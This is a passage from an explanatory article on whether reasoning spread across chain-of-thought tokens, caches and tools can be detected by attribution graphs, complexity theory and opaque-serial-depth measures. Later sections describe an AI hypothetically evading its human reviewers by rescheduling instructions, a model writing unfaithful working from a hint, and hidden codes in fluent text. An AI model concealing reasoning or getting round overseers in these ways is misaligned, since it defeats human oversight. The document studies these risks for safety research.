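# Hidden reasoning spread across tokens, caches, memory and tools, and whether circuit analysis can find it

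## What circuit analysis examines and how a model carries work from token to token

Large language models write text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Circuit analysis studies how a model's internal parts combine to produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by reverse engineering them. Its most detailed results explain how a model arrived at a single token.

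Many models now write a chain of thought, a long stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Some also save notes to files and call outside tools such as search engines. A computation can run across all of these steps, so an explanation of one token may cover only a fragment of it. The worry for AI safety is that a model could carry out reasoning its overseers would object to, in pieces too small to recognise. Whether that is possible, and which methods could reassemble the pieces, depends first on properties of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

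### From one forward pass to the next

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One such run is called a forward pass. The network first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities.

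Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately with a large collection of simple units called neurons. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it takes. Information flows only forwards through the text, because no position can draw on a later one.

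The software around the network then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Both methods are called sampling. The software adds the token to the end of the sequence and the next forward pass begins, so each token depends on the whole prefix, which is the prompt plus everything the model has written since. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) starts from this dependence and notes that multi-step decisions become more opaque as models grow.

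The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing every old position on each pass. Each new pass computes only the new position and reads the stored keys and values.

Work done at one position can reach a later position through the cache or through the written token. The cache can carry far more information because it holds long vectors for every layer, but each layer can read only what lower layers worked out. Layer 20 at a new position can read the results of layers 1 to 19 at an earlier position, while layer 5 can read only those of layers 1 to 4. The written token enters at the bottom of the network, where every layer can use it, but it carries only the identity of one vocabulary entry, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. A model that needs more successive operations than it has layers must send some information through the written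 tokens, so those tokens store state as well as being output.

The cache has a property that matters for everything later. Write x(i, ℓ) for the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ. At the bottom, x(i, 0) is just the embedding of token i. Above that,

x(i, ℓ) = F_ℓ( x(1, ℓ−1), …, x(i, ℓ−1) ),

where F_ℓ stands for the attention and MLP of layer ℓ and uses only the model's fixed weights. Working up from the bottom layer, the tokens up to position i and the weights determine every activation at position i, including the keys and values in the cache. Anyone who holds the weights and the finished transcript can run the transcript through the model again and get back every earlier activation, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The random draws of sampling leave no mark in the cache except through the tokens that they picked. (Some designs also pass hidden state directly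 from one token to the next, and for them the equation needs changing.)

So the transcript and weights determine everything an ordinary transformer carries from token to token, but that does not make the cache's contents readable from the transcript. For example, a person can read a line of verse without knowing that the network has already computed a rhyme for the next line.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

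A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that together explain a particular behaviour. Individual neurons make poor components because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that replaces neurons with more readable units, called features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced one chosen output token on one prompt.

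Construction starts with a second network that imitates the MLPs of the first. Its units, the features, switch on rarely and often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". For layer ℓ, the imitating network reads the residual stream x and computes feature activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) ),

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the output of the MLP at layer ℓ as a weighted sum of the active features from that layer and all layers below it. Because a feature can write to many layers, Ameisen and colleagues call this network a cross-layer transcoder. Training penalises two things: differences from the true MLP outputs, and too much feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

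Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of test cases, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. To analyse a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a more accurate version for that prompt alone. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and hold both fixed. Wherever the features don't reproduce an MLP output exactly, they add the difference as an error node. With these corrections, the replacement's activations and outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, though the two models may still compute them by different mechanisms.

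Fixing the attention patterns makes the rest of the arithmetic simple. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t becomes

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

the activation of the source times a weight that sums up every linear path between them. The input to each feature, before its threshold, is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. Sources can sit at the same position as the target or at any earlier one, always in a lower layer. The graph has four kinds of node: features, errors, the embeddings of the tokens in the context, and the output logits at the position under study. Edges run out of embeddings and errors, never into them.

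Even a short prompt yields a graph with millions of edges. The researchers choose an output token to explain, trace influence backwards from its logit, and prune whatever contributes little. With default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour, but it can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then label the features by hand, based on texts that activate them, and group similar ones. Finally, they suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the rest of the network responds as expected from the graph.

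For the addition prompt "36+59=", the Haiku graph has one set of paths that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes "the sum ends in 5", the other paths promote "the sum is near 92", and together they favour 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, which is consistent with separate paths. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 instead gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

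### How often the graphs succeed, and what they miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, but they built the tool and so had reason to report a higher number. They present their published cases as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Error nodes account for part of the shortfall. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for finding concealed reasoning, since a transcoder trained on ordinary text does worst on unusual text.

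The fixed attention patterns cause a different gap, because a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention went there. For example, when Haiku is given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally", and the graph traces that output to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show how the model found that word among all the others, which is the interesting part. The researchers write that in many cases this omission made the graphs "essentially useless".

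Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this four months later in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score before normalisation is a product of the residual streams at two positions, so they could split it into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads responded to features for names of aunts and uncles at the position of "Sally". Scaling those features down within the heads stopped the model from repeating the name. But how much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores for the others, and explaining why it didn't attend to those positions still took manual inspection. Their graphs also lost the exact linearity of the earlier ones. More recently, the research group OpenMOSS has built replacement models that cover attention as well as MLPs, and the online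 interpretability platform Neuronpedia now generates such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

A graph can also be wrong about the parts it does contain. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a respectable rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the effect of removing the upstream feature from the real model. In a broader test, they disturbed the real model and the replacement model in the same way. The results were similar one layer later but drifted far apart over many layers. Graphs of active features also omit any feature whose inactivity explains an answer, unless the researcher already suspects it and adds it by hand.

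Other groups have reproduced the basic findings. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in an August 2025 review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, report graphs from several small open models. One of them, Gemma-2 (2B), uses "Texas" features to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", as Haiku does. The review calls attribution graphs "execution traces", which show how a model computed one sum but do not directly give its method for sums in general. The approach does not depend on transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that about a hundred ordinary MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

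Better replacement models and better treatment of attention should raise the success rate. One limit would remain, because it comes from choosing a single output token to explain.

### Where the explanation breaks

Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "4 + 5" that push the model towards outputting 9 and also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The 9 never appears in the text. The model computes 9 and uses it within one forward pass, so one graph can contain both steps.

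Suppose a model receives "(4 + 5) × 3 − 7 =" and writes its working as 9, then 27, then 20, with each number a single token. The model computes the probabilities for 9 at the last position of the prompt, those for 27 at the position of the 9, and those for 20 at the position of the 27. To find out where the 20 came from, a researcher reruns the model on the transcript and builds a graph with the logit for 20 as its target.

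That graph can contain features at every position in the prompt and at the position of the written 9, provided that their effects reached the final position through the cache. It takes the identity of the written tokens as given, so the 9 and the 27 appear as embeddings with no incoming edges. The logits that favoured 27 over 26 belong to an earlier forward pass and are not in the graph.

| Dependency | Does the graph for "20" contain it? | What else does the researcher need? |
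|---|---|---|
| The written 27 and the 7 in the prompt lead to 20 | Yes | Nothing, if error nodes do not block the trace |
| A result worked out at the position of the written 9 reaches the last position through the cache | Yes | Nothing, with the same proviso |
| The written 9 and the 3 in the prompt lead the model to write 27 | No | A second graph, with 27 as target |
| The 4 and the 5 lead the model to write 9 | No | A third graph, with 9 as target |
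| Attention goes to the 7 and not to the 3 | No | An analysis of queries and keys |
| Sampling picks 27 when 26 also had some probability | No | A record of the random draw, since a graph explains only the logits |

The same intermediate result can take both routes. While preparing to write 27, the network may compute features for "27" at the position of the written 9, and these stay in the cache. The final position can then get the number from the written token, from the cached features, or from both. The graph for 20 would show the cached features if they contributed to that output, but it would not show that they had also caused the model to write 27.

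The study of rhyme by Lindsey and colleagues shows this structure in a real model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back past the whole second line to the line break before it, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. With this single graph, the researchers could trace a plan back across several generated words, but they could not explain those words. To explain "like", they built a second graph with "like" as its target. The same "rabbit" features appeared there too, promoting features for comparisons.

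Interventions supported this. Changing the planned word at the line break altered the final word, but changing it at other positions had no effect. Across 25 poems, injecting a different planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time, and in the sample lines it also changed the earlier words to fit. The plan affected the ending both through the cache and through each rewritten word, which became input to the next pass. Neither graph alone covers both routes. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the transcoder lacked the right features.

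In principle, a researcher can explain a whole transcript by building one graph for each generated token and joining the graphs where the output token of one is an input to the next. In practice, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would require 10,000 pruned graphs, each of which must be labeled and tested. Success rates are also discouraging. If one graph in four is satisfactory, and we make the crude assumption that failures are independent, all three graphs in the arithmetic example would be satisfactory about once in 64 attempts.

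### Three claims about hidden computation

Discussions of reasoning spread over many steps often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that no single step holds the whole computation. This is true of the three-token sum, where nothing is hidden because a reader sees 9, 27 and 20 in order. Written reasoning is meant to spread work over steps. To establish the claim for a given behaviour, a researcher has to show that the answer depends on operations in more than one forward pass.

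A stronger claim, that the written text does not show the computation, can be true of a single forward pass. After answering 36+59, Haiku explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its graph shows parallel estimates of the sum's size and last digit. In a more misleading case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and hinted that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote down a value for the cosine as though it had calculated one. The graph for that value shows that Haiku had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. A graph for one token in the middle of the working revealed this, although the researchers had picked the prompt with a good guess about what they would find.

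The strongest claim is that no available analysis of the full trace could find the computation. The full trace consists of a run's tokens, its activations at every position, its tool calls and their results, and its stored files. For an ordinary transformer, an investigator can recompute all the activations from the tokens and weights, so complete logs of tools and files would supply the rest of the trace. The claim must therefore be that no current method, applied to all of this material together, could pick out the computation. A failed attribution graph is weak support for this claim because it tests one method on one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that a graph showing nothing suspicious should only modestly lower anyone's estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous.

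## Theoretical limits on reasoning that never appears in text

A transformer can perform only a limited number of operations in a row without writing a token, because only a written token carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Researchers use complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, to determine what this limit prevents a model from working out without writing.

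### Serial and parallel work

Some computations can be split into steps that run at the same time. To add 1,024 numbers, 512 people can each add one pair, 256 people can then add those results in pairs, and so on, so all 1,023 additions take only ten rounds. Other computations seem to require steps that run one after another. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large number whose prime factors are secret, and repeating this a million times. Nobody knows how to start the last squaring before the previous one has finished, and some cryptography relies on that.

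Theorists describe both kinds of work with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. These are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside a model. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

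The class AC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. The number of gates must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count. NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most theorists believe that it is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

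### What one forward pass can compute

A longer prompt gives a transformer more positions to process but no more layers, so its computation gets wider but hardly deeper. Constant-depth circuits are therefore a good model of it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a single forward pass stays within TC⁰. The proof assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each stored number grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is just enough to point to a position in the text or hold a count.

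Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, and rounds after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that under those conditions one pass stays within AC⁰, a tighter limit than TC⁰. An AC⁰ circuit cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones, so any fixed transformer of this kind fails at that task once the string is long enough. For logarithmic precision with the same step-by-step rounding, they confirmed the TC⁰ limit only for numbers without an exponent part, leaving the floating-point case open. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

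The standard example of a problem beyond this limit is to follow five objects through a list of n shuffles and report where they end up. This is as hard as any problem in NC¹. At logarithmic precision, the argument that no fixed transformer can solve it in one pass at every length depends on the conjecture that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. At constant precision, the argument needs no conjecture, because the problem is provably outside AC⁰.

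These theorems describe what happens to a fixed model as the input grows without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular model fails, which may be large. A model can combine shuffles in pairs, like the numbers in the addition example, so a list of 1,000 shuffles needs about ten rounds. A network with dozens of layers might have enough layers for that.

### What written steps add

Li and colleagues show how writing intermediate results removes the limit. They take any circuit of ordinary two-input gates and order the gates so that each comes after those it depends on. The model then writes the value of one gate per token. Its positional encoding (the part of the input that marks each token's place in the text) holds the next gate's type and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches those two values from the prompt or from tokens already written, and the MLP computes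 the gate. Each written value re-enters the network at the first layer, so it can pass through all the layers again. With T written tokens, a transformer of constant depth can therefore reproduce a circuit of T gates, however deep that circuit is.

Merrill and Sabharwal reach similar conclusions by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one written token for each of its steps. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve with t written tokens, they show that

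TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

The model can do whatever a Turing machine can do in about t steps, but no more than a Turing machine can do with about t + log n cells of memory.

| Written tokens, for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems within AC⁰ (constant precision) or TC⁰ (logarithmic precision) |
| About log n | Still only problems within those classes |
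| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the list of shuffles |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row matters for concealment because a very short note adds little to what the model can compute. A model that writes T binary tokens has 2^T possible notes. A parallel circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have chosen. When T is the logarithm of n, there are only about n notes to try. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

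Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume that each attention head spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that layers can normalise a chosen part of the residual stream. Their upper bounds hold without these assumptions. Li and colleagues' positive results allow a different set of weights for each input length and let the residual stream widen with the logarithm of that length. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

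Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the list of shuffles. Without written steps, the models were right about 20% of the time, no better than picking one of five objects at random. A control experiment helps explain why. It gave models the same intermediate results as training targets but did not feed those results back in as input. These models had as much information to learn from as those with a chain of thought, but they still did badly because they could not run the intermediate results through the network again from the first layer.

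These results concern solving a problem on every input, so a model that fails on one input in a million counts as failing. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore study average accuracy in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on random inputs. They prove that, however a model was trained, its accuracy cannot stay above this ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with anything that does not depend on the chain's content, such as dots or a repetition of the question. For shuffles drawn from a particular set of 60, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing. (At logarithmic precision, that value must again depend on NC¹ being larger than TC⁰, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the task.) The researchers also trained four-layer transformers on such tasks. With a written chain,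 the models solved every length tested, up to 128 shuffles, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

A related theorem in *Ceiling of a Task* bears on whether anyone could recover the reasoning. The model produces its answer in one forward pass after the chain ends, so a shallow computation can derive the answer from the prompt and the finished chain. The result of the long serial work must therefore be in the tokens. But a person may not be able to understand those tokens, since the theorem guarantees only that the model itself can decode them.

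### Why filler tokens add breadth

When a model writes a row of dots before its answer, these filler tokens carry no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. The bottom-layer inputs at these positions are known in advance because every token is a dot. So no result from the top of the network gets back to the bottom, and the longest chain of dependent steps is still one pass through the layers.

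Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) give a formal argument in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. A circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer on n tokens. If we add a polynomial number of dots, the circuit's depth stays constant and its size stays polynomial in n, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. The transformer therefore stays within TC⁰ with or without the dots.

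The dots can still be useful inside that class. Pfau and colleagues use a puzzle called 3SUM, where the task is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. Take the items A = (0, 5), B = (7, 5), C = (2, 2) and D = (1, 3). The model can give each of the six pairs its own dot. At the dot for C and D, one layer computes the sum (3, 5). The next layer searches for an item that brings both digits to ten and finds B. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs and needs that many dots, but still only these three steps. More generally, a problem that requires checking every combination of k items from a list of n needs about n^k dots, provided that the positional encodings let each dot find its own combination.

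A person would more likely solve the puzzle by adding the first digits of three items and going on to the second digits only if the first digits summed to zero. Each step then depends on the results of earlier steps. Pfau and colleagues call this instance-adaptive computation. Dots cannot support it over many steps, because a dot cannot carry the result computed at an earlier dot back to the bottom layers.

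Pfau and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that models without dots cannot solve large cases of 3SUM. In their experiments, small models trained for the purpose did much better with dots. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that filler tokens, which they call pause tokens, add computational power. They assign each pause token to a gate or a wire of a constant-depth circuit and put the wiring plan in the positional encodings. One transformer layer copies gate values to the wire tokens and the next combines them at the gate tokens, so two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. With polynomially many pause tokens, transformers can compute exactly AC⁰ at constant precision and exactly TC⁰ at logarithmic precision.

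The proof that pause tokens let a model solve more problems covers only constant precision and a residual stream whose width grows with the logarithm of the input length n. It also allows different weights for each input length. If a single efficient procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade can prove the gain only for a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pause tokens. They also show that pause tokens cannot replace layers. For any number of layers, a model with some larger number can solve additional problems, even when both models can use any polynomial number of pause tokens.

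So while writing meaningless text, a model might compare thousands of candidates at once, but it could not follow a long plan in which each move depends on the outcome of the last. The theorems treat the number of layers as a constant, so they don't show how long a plan must be before a 60-layer network can't follow it.

### Counting the steps in a real model

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a numerical measure of the limit on reasoning that never appears in text, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They argue that counting layers is not enough because it is unclear what a layer is. An attention layer involves more successive operations than a single matrix multiplication, and new designs may have no obvious layers.

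They count elementary operations instead. Each gate in their circuits may do one of two things: combine two real numbers with an associative operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of a network that computes a function f is

Depth(f) = min over C [ max over P in C of length(P) ],

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f with a number of gates polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, and P ranges over the paths from input to output. In words, find the longest path in each circuit, then choose the circuit whose longest path is shortest.

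The user turns this into a measure of hidden reasoning by marking some points of the computation as interpretable. For each interpretable point u, let f_u be the function that produces u from the interpretable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest Depth(f_u) over all u, which is the longest run of dependent operations between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer with interpretable tokens, that run is the forward pass for the last token, which has the longest context.

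Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. A sum of k numbers counts as log₂ k steps, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this rule with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a sum and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies the ReLU (1), for a total of 2.
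- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the ReLU (1), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a total of 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling each hidden layer to eight neurons would raise this bound only to 11, because each of the two sums would take one more round. A third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13.

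The same rule applies to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers. In 52 of the layers, attention reaches back only over a window of recent tokens, and each of those layers costs 185 operations. The other ten attend to the full context of T tokens and cost 165 + 2 log₂ T each, because attention adds up T numbers twice. The embedding at the start and the normalisation and output at the end cost 52. This gives

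52 × 185 + 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) + 52 = 11,322 + 20 log₂ T.

The bound on sequential operations is 11,522 with 1,024 tokens of context and 11,662 with 131,072 tokens. It rises by 140 operations, or about 1.2%, while the number of positions working in parallel grows 128-fold. If all the extra tokens were dots, the model could do much more computation in parallel but almost no more in sequence.

Of the 185 operations in a windowed layer, 76 belong to four normalisation steps, which only rescale the numbers. Most of the rest come from adding up long lists, so the figure of 11,662 should not be read as that many steps of thought.

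### Redwood's test for a readable step

The result depends on which points the user marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point qualifies. One is to test whether people, or other models standing in for them, can answer questions about the reasoning from that point alone. The other is to look at how developers trained the point. If they trained it to imitate human writing and applied little other pressure to it, the model probably uses its contents in roughly the sense a reader would take from them.

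Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the idea about training into a fixed test later in 2026. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, they count a point as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce human-understandable material at that point in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it imitates existing text. Code, structured data and images count too.
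- Later changes have not given it new kinds of output there, such as invented symbols or raw activations.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats these outputs as some other kind of data, for example as a coded copy of its own activations.

They also require that training not send gradients back through the point, though this should follow from the other requirements. Gradients are the signals used to adjust each part of a network during training. If they flowed through the tokens, they could gradually reshape the tokens into whatever helps the next layer most, whether or not a person could read the result.

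Developers can apply this test before training starts, because it needs only the design, the training recipe and the plan for running the model. But it ignores what the text looks like after training. If reinforcement learning (training by reward) turns a chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, because a test of legibility would have to wait until the model exists and might tempt developers to train the text to look clean.

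They also changed the arithmetic, and their measure, which they call NLS depth, differs from the earlier one in several ways.

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What one gate may do | Combine two numbers by an associative operation, or apply a piecewise smooth function to one | Any function from two 32-bit values to one |
| Largest circuit allowed | Polynomial in the number of parameters | 10²⁶ gates |
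| Chain of thought that training has garbled | May stop counting as readable | Still counts as readable |
| Weighted mixtures of tokens fed back into the model | Readable | Not readable |
| Bound for Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 1,954 |

The last row describes one and the same network. The more flexible gates let Sheffield and colleagues pack two 16-bit numbers into one input, merge several successive operations into a single gate and run normalisation alongside other work. For a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of width d and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

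NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds 60. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely followed the number of layers. No open-weight model with a chain of thought had a depth above 17,000. Depth grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model with 16 times as many of these parameters would be about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing as it has, they expect depth to double every three to four years. They know less about closed models, but would be surprised to find one with more than twice the open-weight maximum.

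Two models did not fit the trend. Kimi-K3 has extra depth because its attention is partly recurrent, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a mild but real concern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high score is a false alarm. Each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation routines of about 100 steps, which together put 12,200 operations on the longest path. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not carry hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high score to a flaw in their definition.

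### How far to trust a depth figure

Nobody has an efficient way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so all of these numbers are upper bounds taken from known circuits, and the true depths may be far smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically, and its figures for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand. Comparisons therefore make sense only between models whose depth was counted in the same way. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a well-known public model's depth.

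Limits on circuit size are meant to exclude lookup tables. Any function has a shallow circuit that stores the right answer to every possible input, so without a size limit even a model with thousands of hidden steps would count as shallow. For prompts of just ten tokens from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144, such a table would need about 10⁵⁴ rows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that a size limit may miss other unnatural shortcuts. For practical decisions, they suggest considering only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

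Even knowing a model's exact depth would not show how much hidden reasoning it can do. Training can teach a model to do in one forward pass what used to take several written steps, which improves its hidden reasoning without changing its depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider testing this ability directly by running models without a chain of thought. Such tests would be closer to what matters for safety, but a poor score might only mean that the model performed below its ability, and heavy training for the test might create the ability it was meant to measure. The researchers regard depth as a complement to these tests.

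Depth matters because dangerous projects seem to need long reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself and must develop and revise a strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer some theoretical support, pointing out that planning in a standard model of decisions under uncertainty is probably beyond low-depth circuits. But that result concerns the hardest cases as they grow without limit. A particular harmful plan might be short, or the model might have learned it in training and have little left to work out. Sheffield and colleagues agree that some bad behaviour needs no long hidden reasoning. Depth also doesn't measure how much work happens in parallel, so they propose a separate count of the arithmetic between readable points.

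The bound depends most on which points in the computation count as readable. Suppose Gemma 3 27B writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If a reader can understand them, the bound stays below 11,700. If not, the 10,000 forward passes count as one long path and the bound exceeds 110 million, even though the model, the text and every activation are the same. Designs that pass hidden state directly from one token to the next lengthen the path in a similar way, and a memory of stored activations that persists between conversations removes the bound altogether. Text could also, in theory, carry a hidden code, so that fluent prose means one thing to a reader and another to the model. A readable token shows one intermediate result, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that it may not show the method that produced it.

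## The argument that a concealed plan could be divided among many steps

Because a model can carry results forward in the tokens it writes, it can spread a long computation over its output. The concern about concealment adds a claim about the people who check the model. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model can divide a useful computation among many steps.
2. Each step can look ordinary on its own.
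3. An auditor inspects the steps one at a time.
4. The auditor therefore misses the plan.

The one-gate-per-token construction by Li and colleagues supports the first two premises, since a single AND gate looks the same in a payroll program and in a computer virus. But real models work in larger pieces, and a harmful plan may be easy to recognise in those. The rest of the argument depends on what the pieces look like and how auditors work.

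### Deception built from ordinary parts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that deception can arise from parts that are not themselves deceptive. He imagines an AI system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has acquired internal mechanisms that shut down any thought leading toward deception. The system notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because human operators review the instructions, but the mechanisms stop the system whenever it starts to think about avoiding review.

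The system then translates the problem into an abstract form, as it has learned to do whenever it is stuck. It represents the operators as nodes in a graph, with weights for how carefully each of them checks. A general search method finds the best solution, which is to send the instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen smaller requests. The system has found a way around its overseers without having a thought that the mechanisms recognised as deceptive. Those mechanisms had never operated on graphs, and extending them to graphs might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. A later post, *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, illustrates the idea more simply with people, who can mislead someone without ever asking themselves how to deceive that person.

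Soares calls his story fanciful and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. He argues that deceiving the operators really would help the system reach its goals, and that a system good at discovering useful facts can discover this one by many routes. He also argues that developers can't train away a habit such as looking at problems from another angle without crippling the system. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center read a draft and asked why the system would resort to graph search instead of something more mundane. Soares agreed that this needed more explanation.

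One reader of the post suggested a classifier that judges whole plans, including any plan to look for loopholes in the classifier. A system with such a classifier would not search for workarounds and could find one only by accident. The same reader noted that the classifier might fail because a translated plan could look unlike anything in its training data.

The story supports the claim that each part can look ordinary, but it doesn't show that the whole is unreadable. To use the solution, the system must keep track of which node stands for which operator. An auditor who combined that information with the chosen schedule could work out what the schedule was for.

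### Reading single parts and changing them

Parity gives an exact version of the same point. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose four steps of a computation each leave behind one bit, and the model takes some action only if

P = b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃ ⊕ b₄

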